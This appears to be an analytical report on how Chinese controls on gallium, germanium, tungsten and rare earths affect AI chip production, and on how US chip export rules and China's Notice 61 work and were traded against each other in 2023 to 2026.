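Gallium is more useful in the components around AI processors than in the processors themselves. Manufacturers use gallium arsenide to make lasers that send data through optical fibres, and gallium nitride to make compact power converters. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some lasers, and silicon can replace gallium nitride in many converters, though the silicon versions are bulkier and produce more heat. China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026).

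American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, although China banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 until November 2025. Buyers in other countries evidently had gallium to sell. The average import price rose by about 30%, to $580 a kilogram. Schnebele also reports that factories recover substantial amounts of gallium from their own production scrap. American users held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, enough for about two months.

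Germanium makes the core of an optical fibre bend light, which keeps the signal inside. Chipmakers also use germane, a gas containing germanium, to grow silicon-germanium layers that speed up some transistors in advanced processors. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) lists silicon and gallium arsenide as substitutes in certain electronics, but a chipmaker that replaced the silicon-germanium layers in an existing process would have to redesign and requalify the transistor. China is the leading producer, but data on world output are too poor to calculate its exact share.

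China's germanium ban hurt American buyers more than its gallium ban did. US imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in 2025, to 7 tonnes, and the average price doubled to about $4,100 a kilogram. Imports of germanium dioxide, mostly from Belgium and Canada, rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, probably because buyers were stocking up ahead of possible tariffs. Combined imports of the metal and dioxide fell by a quarter. Germanium is easier to recover than yttrium, since recyclers collect it from lens-grinding and fibre-production waste and from old military equipment.

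Tungsten has a more direct role in AI chips, where it forms the contacts that connect the transistors to the wiring above. The chip does not work without these contacts. To make them, chipmakers pass tungsten hexafluoride gas and hydrogen over the hot wafer. The gases react and leave metallic tungsten in holes too narrow to fill easily by other means. Molybdenum can replace tungsten in some places, and memory makers have started to use it, but the change requires different equipment and a new process.

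*Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026) reports that China mined 67,000 of the world's 85,000 tonnes of tungsten in 2025, or 79%. The price of tungsten concentrate in Rotterdam doubled that year, after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese tungsten and China restricted its exports. *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) reports that the price of tungsten hexafluoride gas tripled in the year to June 2026, to about $250 a kilogram. Tungsten powder accounts for more than 60% of the cost of making the gas, so producers cannot absorb such a large rise in the price of tungsten. Two Japanese producers reportedly planned to stop production in July and had warned Samsung and other customers.

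Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026) write in *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* that the gas was still available in mid-July, but that customers take 18 to 24 months to qualify a new source, meaning to test it until they trust it in production. Companies rarely publish such figures for coatings, slurries or targets. Customers are cautious about all these materials because a small impurity can ruin months of wafers before anyone traces the cause.

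### Small quantities and large losses

Some analysts conclude that data centres need too little of these materials for a shortage to delay them. Official statistics show that American factories consumed only 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, out of world production of about 900 tonnes. About 14 of the 19 tonnes went into integrated circuits, but the US Geological Survey does not separate data centres from other uses. *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth*, by the consultancy Lux Research, assumes that companies build 120 gigawatts of new data centres by 2030. It finds that these would need 10% or less of annual world production of nearly every material, and concludes that mineral shortages will not slow construction.

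That conclusion does not follow from the quantities, because world production is the wrong comparison when one country controls most of it. If data centres needed only 2% of the world's gallium, they would use 18 tonnes a year, twice what all producers outside China made in 2025. Lux Research's estimate also counts only the materials in the computing hardware itself. It includes the magnets in a hard drive but not the yttrium on the walls of the machines that etched the chips, or the cerium oxide used to polish them.

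The opposing claim is that a fab can stop for lack of a trace input. An input's cost is a poor guide to how much a fab depends on it. Suppose a hypothetical fab earns $500 million a month and its etching machines need coatings made from 50 kilograms of yttrium oxide a month. The oxide costs $450 at the Chinese price and $57,500 at the European price of November 2026, which is still about 0.01% of revenue. But if the fab had to shut down for lack of coatings, it would lose $500 million a month.

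Stocks delay that loss, and recycling and other suppliers make the stocks last longer. If stocks would cover $S$ months of normal use, and recycling and other suppliers still provide a fraction $f$ of what the fab needs, then

$$\text{months until the stocks run out} = \frac{S}{1 - f}$$

Suppose the imaginary fab has six months of stock and needs 18 months to qualify a new supplier. With no other supply, it closes for 12 months and loses $6 billion. If recycling and other suppliers cover half its needs, the stock lasts 12 months, the fab runs at half capacity for the remaining six, and the loss falls to $1.5 billion. If they cover two-thirds, the stock lasts all 18 months and the fab loses nothing. A real fab would lose less than this because it could run for a while on poorer coatings.

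Japan's imports of yttrium in early 2026 were about a quarter of their 2024 level. At that rate, a stock that covers six months of normal use would last about eight months. Chipmakers can do better than the average buyer because they can pay more. The largest uses of yttrium are ceramics and phosphors, and a manufacturer of ordinary ceramics has to stop buying at prices a chipmaker could easily afford. But chipmakers mostly buy finished parts, so they depend on coating firms that may run out of material or money first. Chinese exporters can also refuse a sale at any price if they object to the final user.

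None of these shortages had caused a documented loss of AI chip output by mid-November 2026. An industry source rated the severity of the yttrium shortage "9 out of 10" in November 2025, but Reuters found three months later that it had not yet affected chip production. As of August 2026, Japan's makers of chipmaking equipment had had no major disruptions, though they were using up their stocks. Chipmakers in the United States and Britain said in September that they could still get enough material, but with more paperwork and at higher prices (Pao, 2026, *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports*). Kioxia, a Japanese flash memory maker, said in the autumn that its production was unaffected.

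The chip industry has a good record of coping with such shocks. TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect*, a note on a different shortage, argues that supply managers prevented any real shortage in past disasters. Unlike those disasters, China's licensing may be permanent. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) recounts an October 2026 Financial Times report in which Japanese officials and traders warned that a lack of yttrium could disrupt chip production within months. Japan's trade minister denied that supplies were about to run out, but the government keeps the size of its reserves secret.

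Minor losses might also be hard to notice. HBM and packaging already limit how many AI chips the world makes, so a logic fab could lose some wafers without reducing the number of finished chips. The same problem at an HBM factory would reduce that number immediately.

### New supply outside China

A few plants can make a large difference when a mineral's market is small. The table's figure for Sangdong is calculated from its 2,300 tonnes of concentrate a year, assuming the usual tungsten content. The information on the Louisiana plant comes from AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*, and the information on Sangdong comes from Industrial Info.

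| Project | Material | Tonnes a year | Share of 2025 world output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorel-Tracy, Canada (expansion) | scandium oxide | 9 | 11% | Johnston |
| Wagerup, Australia (planned) | gallium | 100 | 11% | Pao |
| Louisiana, United States (planned) | gallium | 50 | 6% | AlCircle |
| Boguty, Kazakhstan (open) | tungsten | 2,400 | 3% | Saloum |
| Sangdong, South Korea (open) | tungsten | about 1,200 | 1% | Industrial Info |

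The two gallium plants together would produce nearly eight times what American factories use. That could end the shortage but also ruin the plants. Ian Lange, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines, warned that "the market is so small it would crash".

New supplies of yttrium will take longer. Lynas, an Australian company, plans to produce it in Malaysia in 2028. Solvay, a chemicals company, will refine Brazilian mixed rare earths in France, but the first shipments are also due in 2028. A demonstration plant in Colorado delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026, mainly for customers' initial tests. Until these sources are working and qualified, fabs outside China will depend on stocks, irregular Chinese shipments and coating materials finished in China.

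Government stockpiles could cover part of the gap, but their contents don't match fabs' needs very well. Johnston reports that planned American purchases for 2025 included magnet materials and up to 1,100 tonnes of lanthanum. The US Defense Logistics Agency has also arranged to buy more than 6 tonnes of scandium oxide from Sorel-Tracy over five years. A stockpile of oxide helps a fab only if someone outside China can turn it into a coating or target that the fab has already approved.

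Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* makes a related criticism of government support for mines and refineries. If a country protects its refiners with higher prices, the manufacturers who buy from them may lose business to competitors using cheaper Chinese material. Rhodium Group thinks this happened in Japan, where efforts to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths appear to have driven some magnet production abroad. A University of Tokyo professor told Keen and Georges that refined rare earths from China cost a fifth or a sixth as much as those made in the West.

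Investors in yttrium also face the risk that China could lower the price by issuing more licences. In November 2026 the owner of the Colorado plant announced a 15-year sales contract for its Brazilian mine, backed by the US government. The contract guarantees minimum prices for the four main magnet metals but not for yttrium.

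## How the rules decide what needs a licence

American officials define an AI chip mainly by how fast it calculates, so a designer can work out from a few numbers whether a new product will need a licence for export to China. Both the United States and China also claim authority over goods that foreign companies make in other countries. To export those goods, a company may have to know what they contain, what technology their maker used and who owns the buyer.

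### TPP and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the exact formula for total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers count the same way on their datasheets, so in practice an exporter multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives

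$$1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, but each number is twice as long, so its TPP is almost the same. When the formats give different results, the highest one counts. BIS ignores the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for matrices in which half the numbers are zero.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4. The two measures together sort data-centre chips into an upper class, a lower class and chips that BIS does not list:

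| TPP | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | upper |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | upper |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | lower |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | lower |
| any other combination | | not listed |

A company needs a licence to sell an upper-class chip to China. For a lower-class chip, it can notify BIS instead, and BIS then decides whether to require a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

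Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for Chinese customers, to stay under these limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 limit. Because its TPP is above 1,600, the H20 also has to stay under the density limit of 3.2. Its die is as large as the H100's, which gives it a density of 2.9.

The density limit stopped Nvidia from simply making a smaller chip. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay under 3.2. On a die of 400 square millimetres, its density would be 5.92, exactly the threshold for the upper class. Nvidia therefore had to use a nearly full-size die and give up about 85% of the H100's calculating speed. The density test also makes it harder for a designer to split a fast chip into several small, dense ones, each just under the speed limit, that a customer could join up again.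 This is still possible with chips whose TPP is below 1,600, which need no licence at any density, but matching one H100 would take ten of them.

Neither measure includes memory. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. An H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, but the difference in performance is much smaller when running trained models, because memory speed is often the limit. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export the H20 after all. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a particular product in this way without changing the list.

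### What the 2022, 2023 and 2024 rules added

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the present system with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Under that rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds: a TPP of at least 4,800, and links that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The link threshold made sense because training depends on fast links. But Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing the links without reducing calculating speed, and it sold the A800 and H800 in China on that basis. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that BIS later removed the link threshold, around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China.

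The 2022 rule also covered chipmaking. BIS required a licence for certain listed machines, and for a much wider range of goods if the exporter knew that a Chinese factory would use them to make advanced chips. It defined advanced chips as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, working memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Americans needed a licence to support such a factory in person, even if they supplied no American goods.

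In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect test and added one for performance density, which it described as a way to preempt future workarounds. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also records a complaint that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but still simplified the calculations.

The 2023 rule extended the chip controls to several dozen more countries, mostly to keep chips from passing through them to China. BIS presumes approval of licence applications for most of these countries. It presumes denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia therefore faces the same presumption of denial as one in Shanghai.

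In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A memory stack needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area is above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, a recent generation, delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 per square millimetre, so any memory that an AI chip designer would want is well above the threshold.

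The HBM control has a large exception for memory already packaged with a processor, if the whole device's main function is processing. Samsung needs a licence to send loose HBM stacks to a Chinese chip designer, but when Nvidia mounts the same stacks beside an H20, the need for a licence depends only on the processor's own status. The control therefore hurts companies that make AI chips in China more than companies that buy them from abroad.

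The same rules added controls on equipment for making HBM, ordinary working memory and advanced packages, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, its main list of restricted buyers, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Most were in China and worked in advanced chipmaking.

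All of these chip tests rely on figures from the designer that a foundry can't easily check. In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres and below belongs to the upper class. An approved designer can overcome the presumption with a datasheet. Otherwise the foundry or an approved packaging company has to confirm that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100. From 2027, packages without HBM may contain somewhat more than 30 billion. A foundry can estimate the number from the die's area and the density of its own process, without relying on the customer's figures.

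### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

In January 2026 BIS moved some chips far above the 4,800 line from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets two limits: a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The licence requirement itself did not change, and BIS can still refuse. The manufacturers' published figures show where the limits fall:

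| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

BIS seems to have set this rule's TPP limit to fit existing chips, since AMD's MI325X comes within half a percent of it. This differs from the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit a rule. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of eligible chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) calls the eligible group a narrow category. It is narrow in the number of products but not necessarily in their value, since an H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of an H20.

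An exporter has to meet many conditions. The product must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product delivered to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. The count starts with the first American delivery, so the allowance is largest for a chip that has sold well for years, and a chip designed only for China would have none.

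The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The rules cover HBM, the most likely limit on production in 2026, only indirectly, through the certification about delays. A million H200s for China would use about six million stacks of HBM.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of the chips and confirm their speed, memory and links. Chips packaged in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China. BIS would still presume denial if the seller shipped them directly or a dealer in a third country sent them on.

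The remaining conditions concern the customer. Military users may not have the chips, and the buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own clients. If it rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer also needs BIS's agreement to share the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) with anyone not named in the application. This condition is unusual because it covers what is made with the chips as well as the chips themselves. BIS would find it hard to check, since files can be sent abroad without passing through customs. A separate rule from November 2026 covers remote use of chips outside China.

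BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year. A single application can cover a great many chips.

### American rules on goods made abroad

A Chinese company can order a chip from TSMC in Taiwan without dealing with an American. BIS regulates such sales through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to certain goods that a foreign company makes with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. TSMC, like every advanced foundry, uses American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. If its customer's chip exceeds the thresholds and will go to China, TSMC needs a licence from BIS, even if the chip contains no American parts.

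BIS has written several versions of the rule, each covering only certain types of product from such a plant when they go to certain destinations or buyers. The 2024 version for chipmaking equipment applies to certain foreign-made tools when the seller knows that they will go to China or another embargoed country. A tool can be covered merely because it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment, and nearly every modern machine contains such a chip. BIS exempts tools from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries whose own controls it considers adequate, so ASML answers mainly to the Dutch government.

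The de minimis rule looks at what a foreign product contains:

$$\text{controlled share} = \frac{\text{value of controlled American content}}{\text{value of the foreign-made product}}$$

For most destinations, including China, American controls apply to a foreign-made product when controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. For Iran and a few other countries the limit is 10%. A German machine worth \$10 million with \$2 million of controlled American parts therefore needs a licence from BIS to go to Iran, but not to go to China unless another rule applies. For some chipmaking tools bound for China the limit is zero, so a single controlled American chip brings the tool under American controls.

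The Affiliates Rule depends on who owns the buyer. An Entity List entry normally applies only to the company it names, not its subsidiaries, because each subsidiary is a separate legal person. A listed company can therefore avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. Under the Affiliates Rule, any company at least 50% owned by listed companies is subject to the same restrictions as those owners. Stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so the rule would cover a joint venture in which one listed company owns 30% and another owns 25%.

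The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule suspended until 10 January 2027. The rule would change little for top AI chips, because any buyer in China already needs a licence for them. It would matter more for spare parts, chemicals and older machines that an unlisted Chinese company can buy without a licence.

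### China's licensing rules and Notice 61

China's basic control is its April 2025 licensing rule for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. A company needs a licence to export them, or certain magnets and sputtering targets that contain them, from China to any country. The rule was still in force in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

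The April rule doesn't cover highly processed goods. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters, collects MOFCOM's published answers to companies' questions in *中国によるレアアース関連貨物及び技術の輸出管理規制の強化について* (2025). Under these answers, a dysprosium magnet needs a licence, but a motor rotor containing the same magnet generally doesn't. Finished sensors, loudspeakers and magnetic phone cases also need no licence. A foreign manufacturer can therefore avoid the licence by moving its assembly to China.

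In October 2025 MOFCOM went much further with MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which claims authority over sales between two foreign countries. Its appendix has two parts. Part 1 lists thirteen materials: the seven metals, four alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. Part 2 lists products made from them, namely three types of magnet, parts that contain those magnets, and a series of sputtering targets. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export

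- a Part 2 product made abroad, if Chinese materials from Part 1 account for at least 0.1% of its value;
- anything on either list made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling;
- anything on either list that originally came from China.

The first test resembles the American de minimis rule, but its threshold is 0.1% rather than the usual 25%. A magnet worth \$100 reaches it with ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The second test resembles the foreign direct product rule. MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号 公布对境外相关稀土物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025) does not require goods covered by this test to contain Chinese rare earths, although CSET's English translation suggests that it does. A European factory that made dysprosium magnets from Australian ore would therefore still need a licence if it used a Chinese process.

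MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users, to buyers on its control list or watch list, and to subsidiaries in which those buyers hold 50% or more. This 50% test is narrower than the American Affiliates Rule, which would impose new licence requirements on subsidiaries. The Chinese test only affects how MOFCOM treats applications that companies already have to make. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, the test also appears to apply only to goods under Notice 61, and China had not published its watch list.

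Case-by-case review applies when the buyer will use the goods to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials for making them. It also applies to research on AI with potential military uses. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* finds these definitions almost identical to the American ones, though the American threshold for flash memory is 128 layers. JETRO's *中国におけるレアアース輸出管理の新たな動向* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, says nobody yet knows how this review would differ from MOFCOM's ordinary review.

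Notice 62, issued the same day, requires a licence to export technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths, for making magnets from them, or for building, repairing or upgrading the production lines. Exporting includes passing on the technology through patent licensing, joint research, consulting or employment, as well as sharing it with a foreigner inside China. Chinese citizens also need permission to give foreign rare earth plants any substantial help. Published knowledge and basic research are exempt, but publishing controlled technology to escape the rule violates it. The notice could greatly slow the new separation plants outside China, whose builders have little of this experience.

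Neither notice was in force in December 2026. China had suspended both in November 2025 and then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). Under a different law, an older Chinese catalogue bans the export of much of the processing technology that Notice 62 covers, so those exports remained banned during the suspension.

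### Does Notice 61 cover machines, processors and drones?

Commentators disagree about which goods Notice 61 would cover. *Tough Rocks* (2025), by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, applies it to any manufactured good in the world with 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, also describes the 0.1% test as applying to products in general. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* limits the notice to the listed magnets and sputtering targets, while Mayer Brown (2025) also includes parts and assemblies containing either.

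The notice supports the narrower readings. The 0.1% test applies to "items listed in part 2", and Part 2 has no entry for machines, chips or vehicles. Part 2 lists "Parts, components, and modules" as the fourth entry under magnets but has no equivalent under sputtering targets, so Mayer Brown's version is too broad for targets.

But a second appendix supports a broader reading. It contains a declaration that each seller must pass on to the next buyer. Under the declaration, if the buyer builds the goods into another item that "can be used independently", that item also needs a licence if Chinese rare earths make up more than 0.1% of its value. Taken literally, this covers finished products of every kind. A template for a letter is an unusual place to extend a law, however, and a MOFCOM spokesperson, quoted in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), called the scope of the controls "limited".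 Still, MOFCOM wrote the declaration, and an exporter would be unwise to ignore it.

Suppose an EUV lithography machine costs \$200 million, which puts the 0.1% threshold at \$200,000. If the machine contained half a tonne of magnets, the high estimate used earlier, and 5% of that were Chinese dysprosium at \$1,000 a kilogram, the dysprosium would be worth \$25,000, an eighth of the threshold. Samarium-cobalt magnets would come closer because the whole alloy is on the list, but half a tonne at \$200 a kilogram is worth \$100,000, half the threshold. The complete machine therefore probably falls below the threshold on either reading.

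Replacement motors for ASML's machines would exceed the threshold. If a motor worth \$100,000 contains one kilogram of Chinese dysprosium, the dysprosium makes up 1% of its value, ten times the 0.1% threshold, and the motor is plainly a part containing a listed magnet. ASML would need a Chinese licence to send that motor from the Netherlands to a customer in Taiwan, and a German supplier would need one to send it to ASML. Geopolitechs cites a source familiar with ASML who said the company was bracing for the effect of the re-export clause. That worry was reasonable even if the finished machines were exempt. JETRO adds that MOFCOM has not explained how to calculate the 0.1%. If officials measured it against the value of the motor inside the machine instead of the whole machine, they could require a licence for the machine as well.

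The rules affect etching machines less than their dependence on yttrium suggests. The coating on their chamber walls is yttrium oxide, and Part 1 lists yttrium metal but not the oxide, so the coating does not count towards whether a machine needs a licence.

**A finished processor** has no magnets, and nothing in Part 2 describes it. A factory uses up its sputtering targets, so a chip with a film made from a target does not contain one. Even under the declaration, an AI chip that sells for \$30,000 would have to contain \$30 worth of the listed materials to need a licence, and a processor contains practically none. For processors, the text of the notice does not support CSET's introduction to its translation, which describes the notice as covering semiconductor and AI devices made outside China. The references to 14-nanometre logic and military AI may have caused the confusion. They describe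 what a buyer will do with a controlled magnet or target and do not make the resulting chip or model a controlled item. The notice could still stop a chip factory by delaying its targets and spare parts.

The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of a German military drone made entirely in Europe except for Chinese rare earths in its motors and computing hardware. The motors would need a licence if they crossed a border on the way to the drone factory and contained dysprosium or terbium, which many cheaper magnets do not. The narrow reading does not cover the complete drone, while under the broad reading, whether it needs a licence depends on its price. If it contains four grams of dysprosium at a dollar a gram, a \$2,000 drone is at 0.2% and needs a licence, but a \$100,000 drone would have to contain 25 times as much to reach the 0.1% threshold. If the factory sold the drone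 to the German army, there would be no export, and it would have to give its customer at most a declaration. If it sold the drone to the Polish army and the notice applied, MOFCOM would in principle refuse a licence.

MOFCOM has no inspectors in German factories, and a company with no Chinese suppliers could probably ignore it. But most companies have Chinese suppliers, and China can cut off their next delivery. China could already do this before Notice 61. Geopolitechs recounts South Korean press reports that, soon after the April 2025 rule, Chinese officials sent letters to manufacturers of transformers, batteries, displays and other goods in South Korea. The officials told them to stop sending equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors, and threatened sanctions if they did not comply.

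## How chip controls and mineral controls were traded against each other

### Farrell and Newman on economic networks

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that whether trade makes governments less willing to coerce each other depends on the shape of the trade network. Companies tend to connect to whichever supplier or intermediary is already largest, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A government with authority over a hub can then use it against countries that have no way around it. Many scholars of international relations had expected trade to discourage coercion, since each government would also hurt itself.

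A country with authority over a hub in an international network can use it to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to block their access, which they call the chokepoint effect. The first term comes from Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. The United States and its allies could make SWIFT hand over information and cut off other countries' banks. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

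A government therefore needs jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that can use that jurisdiction. The United States has long had both in chipmaking. China dominated rare earths by 2010, but its national export control law took effect only in December 2020. Since then MOFCOM has been able to block shipments openly, and it learns from licence forms who uses Chinese minerals and for what.

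### From the 2010 dispute to the December 2024 ban

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Traders then reported that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. China denied ordering an embargo. Japan, which was also under other diplomatic pressure, released the captain within days of the first reports. Shipments resumed in November.

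This hurt China for years afterwards. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, cites estimates that prices rose about tenfold. Japan began to fund supplies elsewhere, and a Japanese state agency financed Lynas's Mount Weld mine in Australia and secured a long-term purchase agreement, according to *How to Implement an Operation Warp Speed for Rare Earths* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The high prices also revived the Mountain Pass mine in California. Then Chinese output recovered, China ended its export quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and prices collapsed. Molycorp, the owner of Mountain Pass, went bankrupt, but Lynas survived.

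At the end of June 2023 the Netherlands published licensing rules for some of ASML's lithography machines, following the American chip controls of October 2022. On 3 July MOFCOM announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. This won China no concessions. BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, and within days MOFCOM announced stricter licensing for graphite.

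On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). MOFCOM replied the next day with a two-part notice, described in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The first part bans exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. The second generally prohibited sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and imposed stricter checks on graphite. BIS did not withdraw its rule, and American buyers got plenty of gallium through other countries, but China gained a measure it could later offer to suspend.

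### Tariffs, rare earths and the H20

President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country on 2 April 2025. Two days later MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Because the rule covers exports to all countries, it became much harder for American companies to buy through a third country, as they had done with gallium. The following week the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Both governments raised their tariffs on each other's goods above 100%.

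The United States and China agreed in Geneva on 12 May to lower the tariffs for 90 days, but American officials soon complained that China was issuing rare earth licences too slowly. American carmakers cut production because they lacked rare earths, according to Ma (2025), in *China’s rare earth controls can ‘forbid any country on Earth from participating*. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted that restriction after talks in London in June, and in mid-July Nvidia announced that the government would license the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly linked the H20 decision to a deal on magnets.

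The United States had introduced both of these chip measures within the previous three months, so China only regained the access it had at the start of April. American manufacturers got more magnets but did not recover their earlier position, because the magnets now came under a licensing system that had not existed in March.

China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Lutnick had said the aim was to get China "addicted" to American chips, as Fishman (2026) recalls in *How to Fight an Economic War*. Chinese officials also had an industrial reason to discourage purchases, because each H20 a Chinese company bought could mean one fewer order for Huawei.

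### The October 2025 escalation and the truce

Chinese and American negotiators met in Madrid in September 2025. He Lifeng, China's vice premier, reportedly asked the United States to remove all its export controls and tariffs. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule instead. IFP cites an estimate that the rule increased the number of Chinese companies under Entity List restrictions from 1,400 to 20,000.

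MOFCOM answered on 9 October with six notices. They included the rules on foreign-made goods and processing technology described in the previous section, and added five more rare earths to the licensing list: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. They also covered lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). MOFCOM had probably prepared the notices earlier and waited for an occasion to issue them, since it can hardly have written them all in ten days. Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100% tariff and limits on software exports.

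Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. China paused the October controls for a year and also suspended the second part of its December 2024 notice, so American companies could again apply to buy gallium, germanium and antimony. China also promised to buy American soybeans. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and lowered some tariffs.

Most of the measures the two sides gave up in Busan were only weeks old. China had not yet enforced most of its October rules, and the US Affiliates Rule had been in force for a month. Apart from the tariff changes and soybean purchases, the largest change since early September was the end of China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports, which helped American buyers. China kept its April licensing system, and the United States kept its older controls on AI chips, HBM and chipmaking equipment.

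### H200 sales and the 2026 summits

In December 2025 Trump went further than the truce required and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% share. BIS published the licensing conditions in January, and the government collected its share through a tariff. China offered no new access to minerals in exchange. As with the H20, it was also reluctant to let its companies buy the chip. Camba wrote in January that Beijing had signalled it would limit H200 purchases, but he expected such limits to be expensive for Chinese firms because they lacked good substitutes.

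Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December and expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. After their May meeting in Beijing, the two countries set up a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the earlier meetings also led to plans for tariff cuts on \$30 billion of goods and better communication on AI risks.

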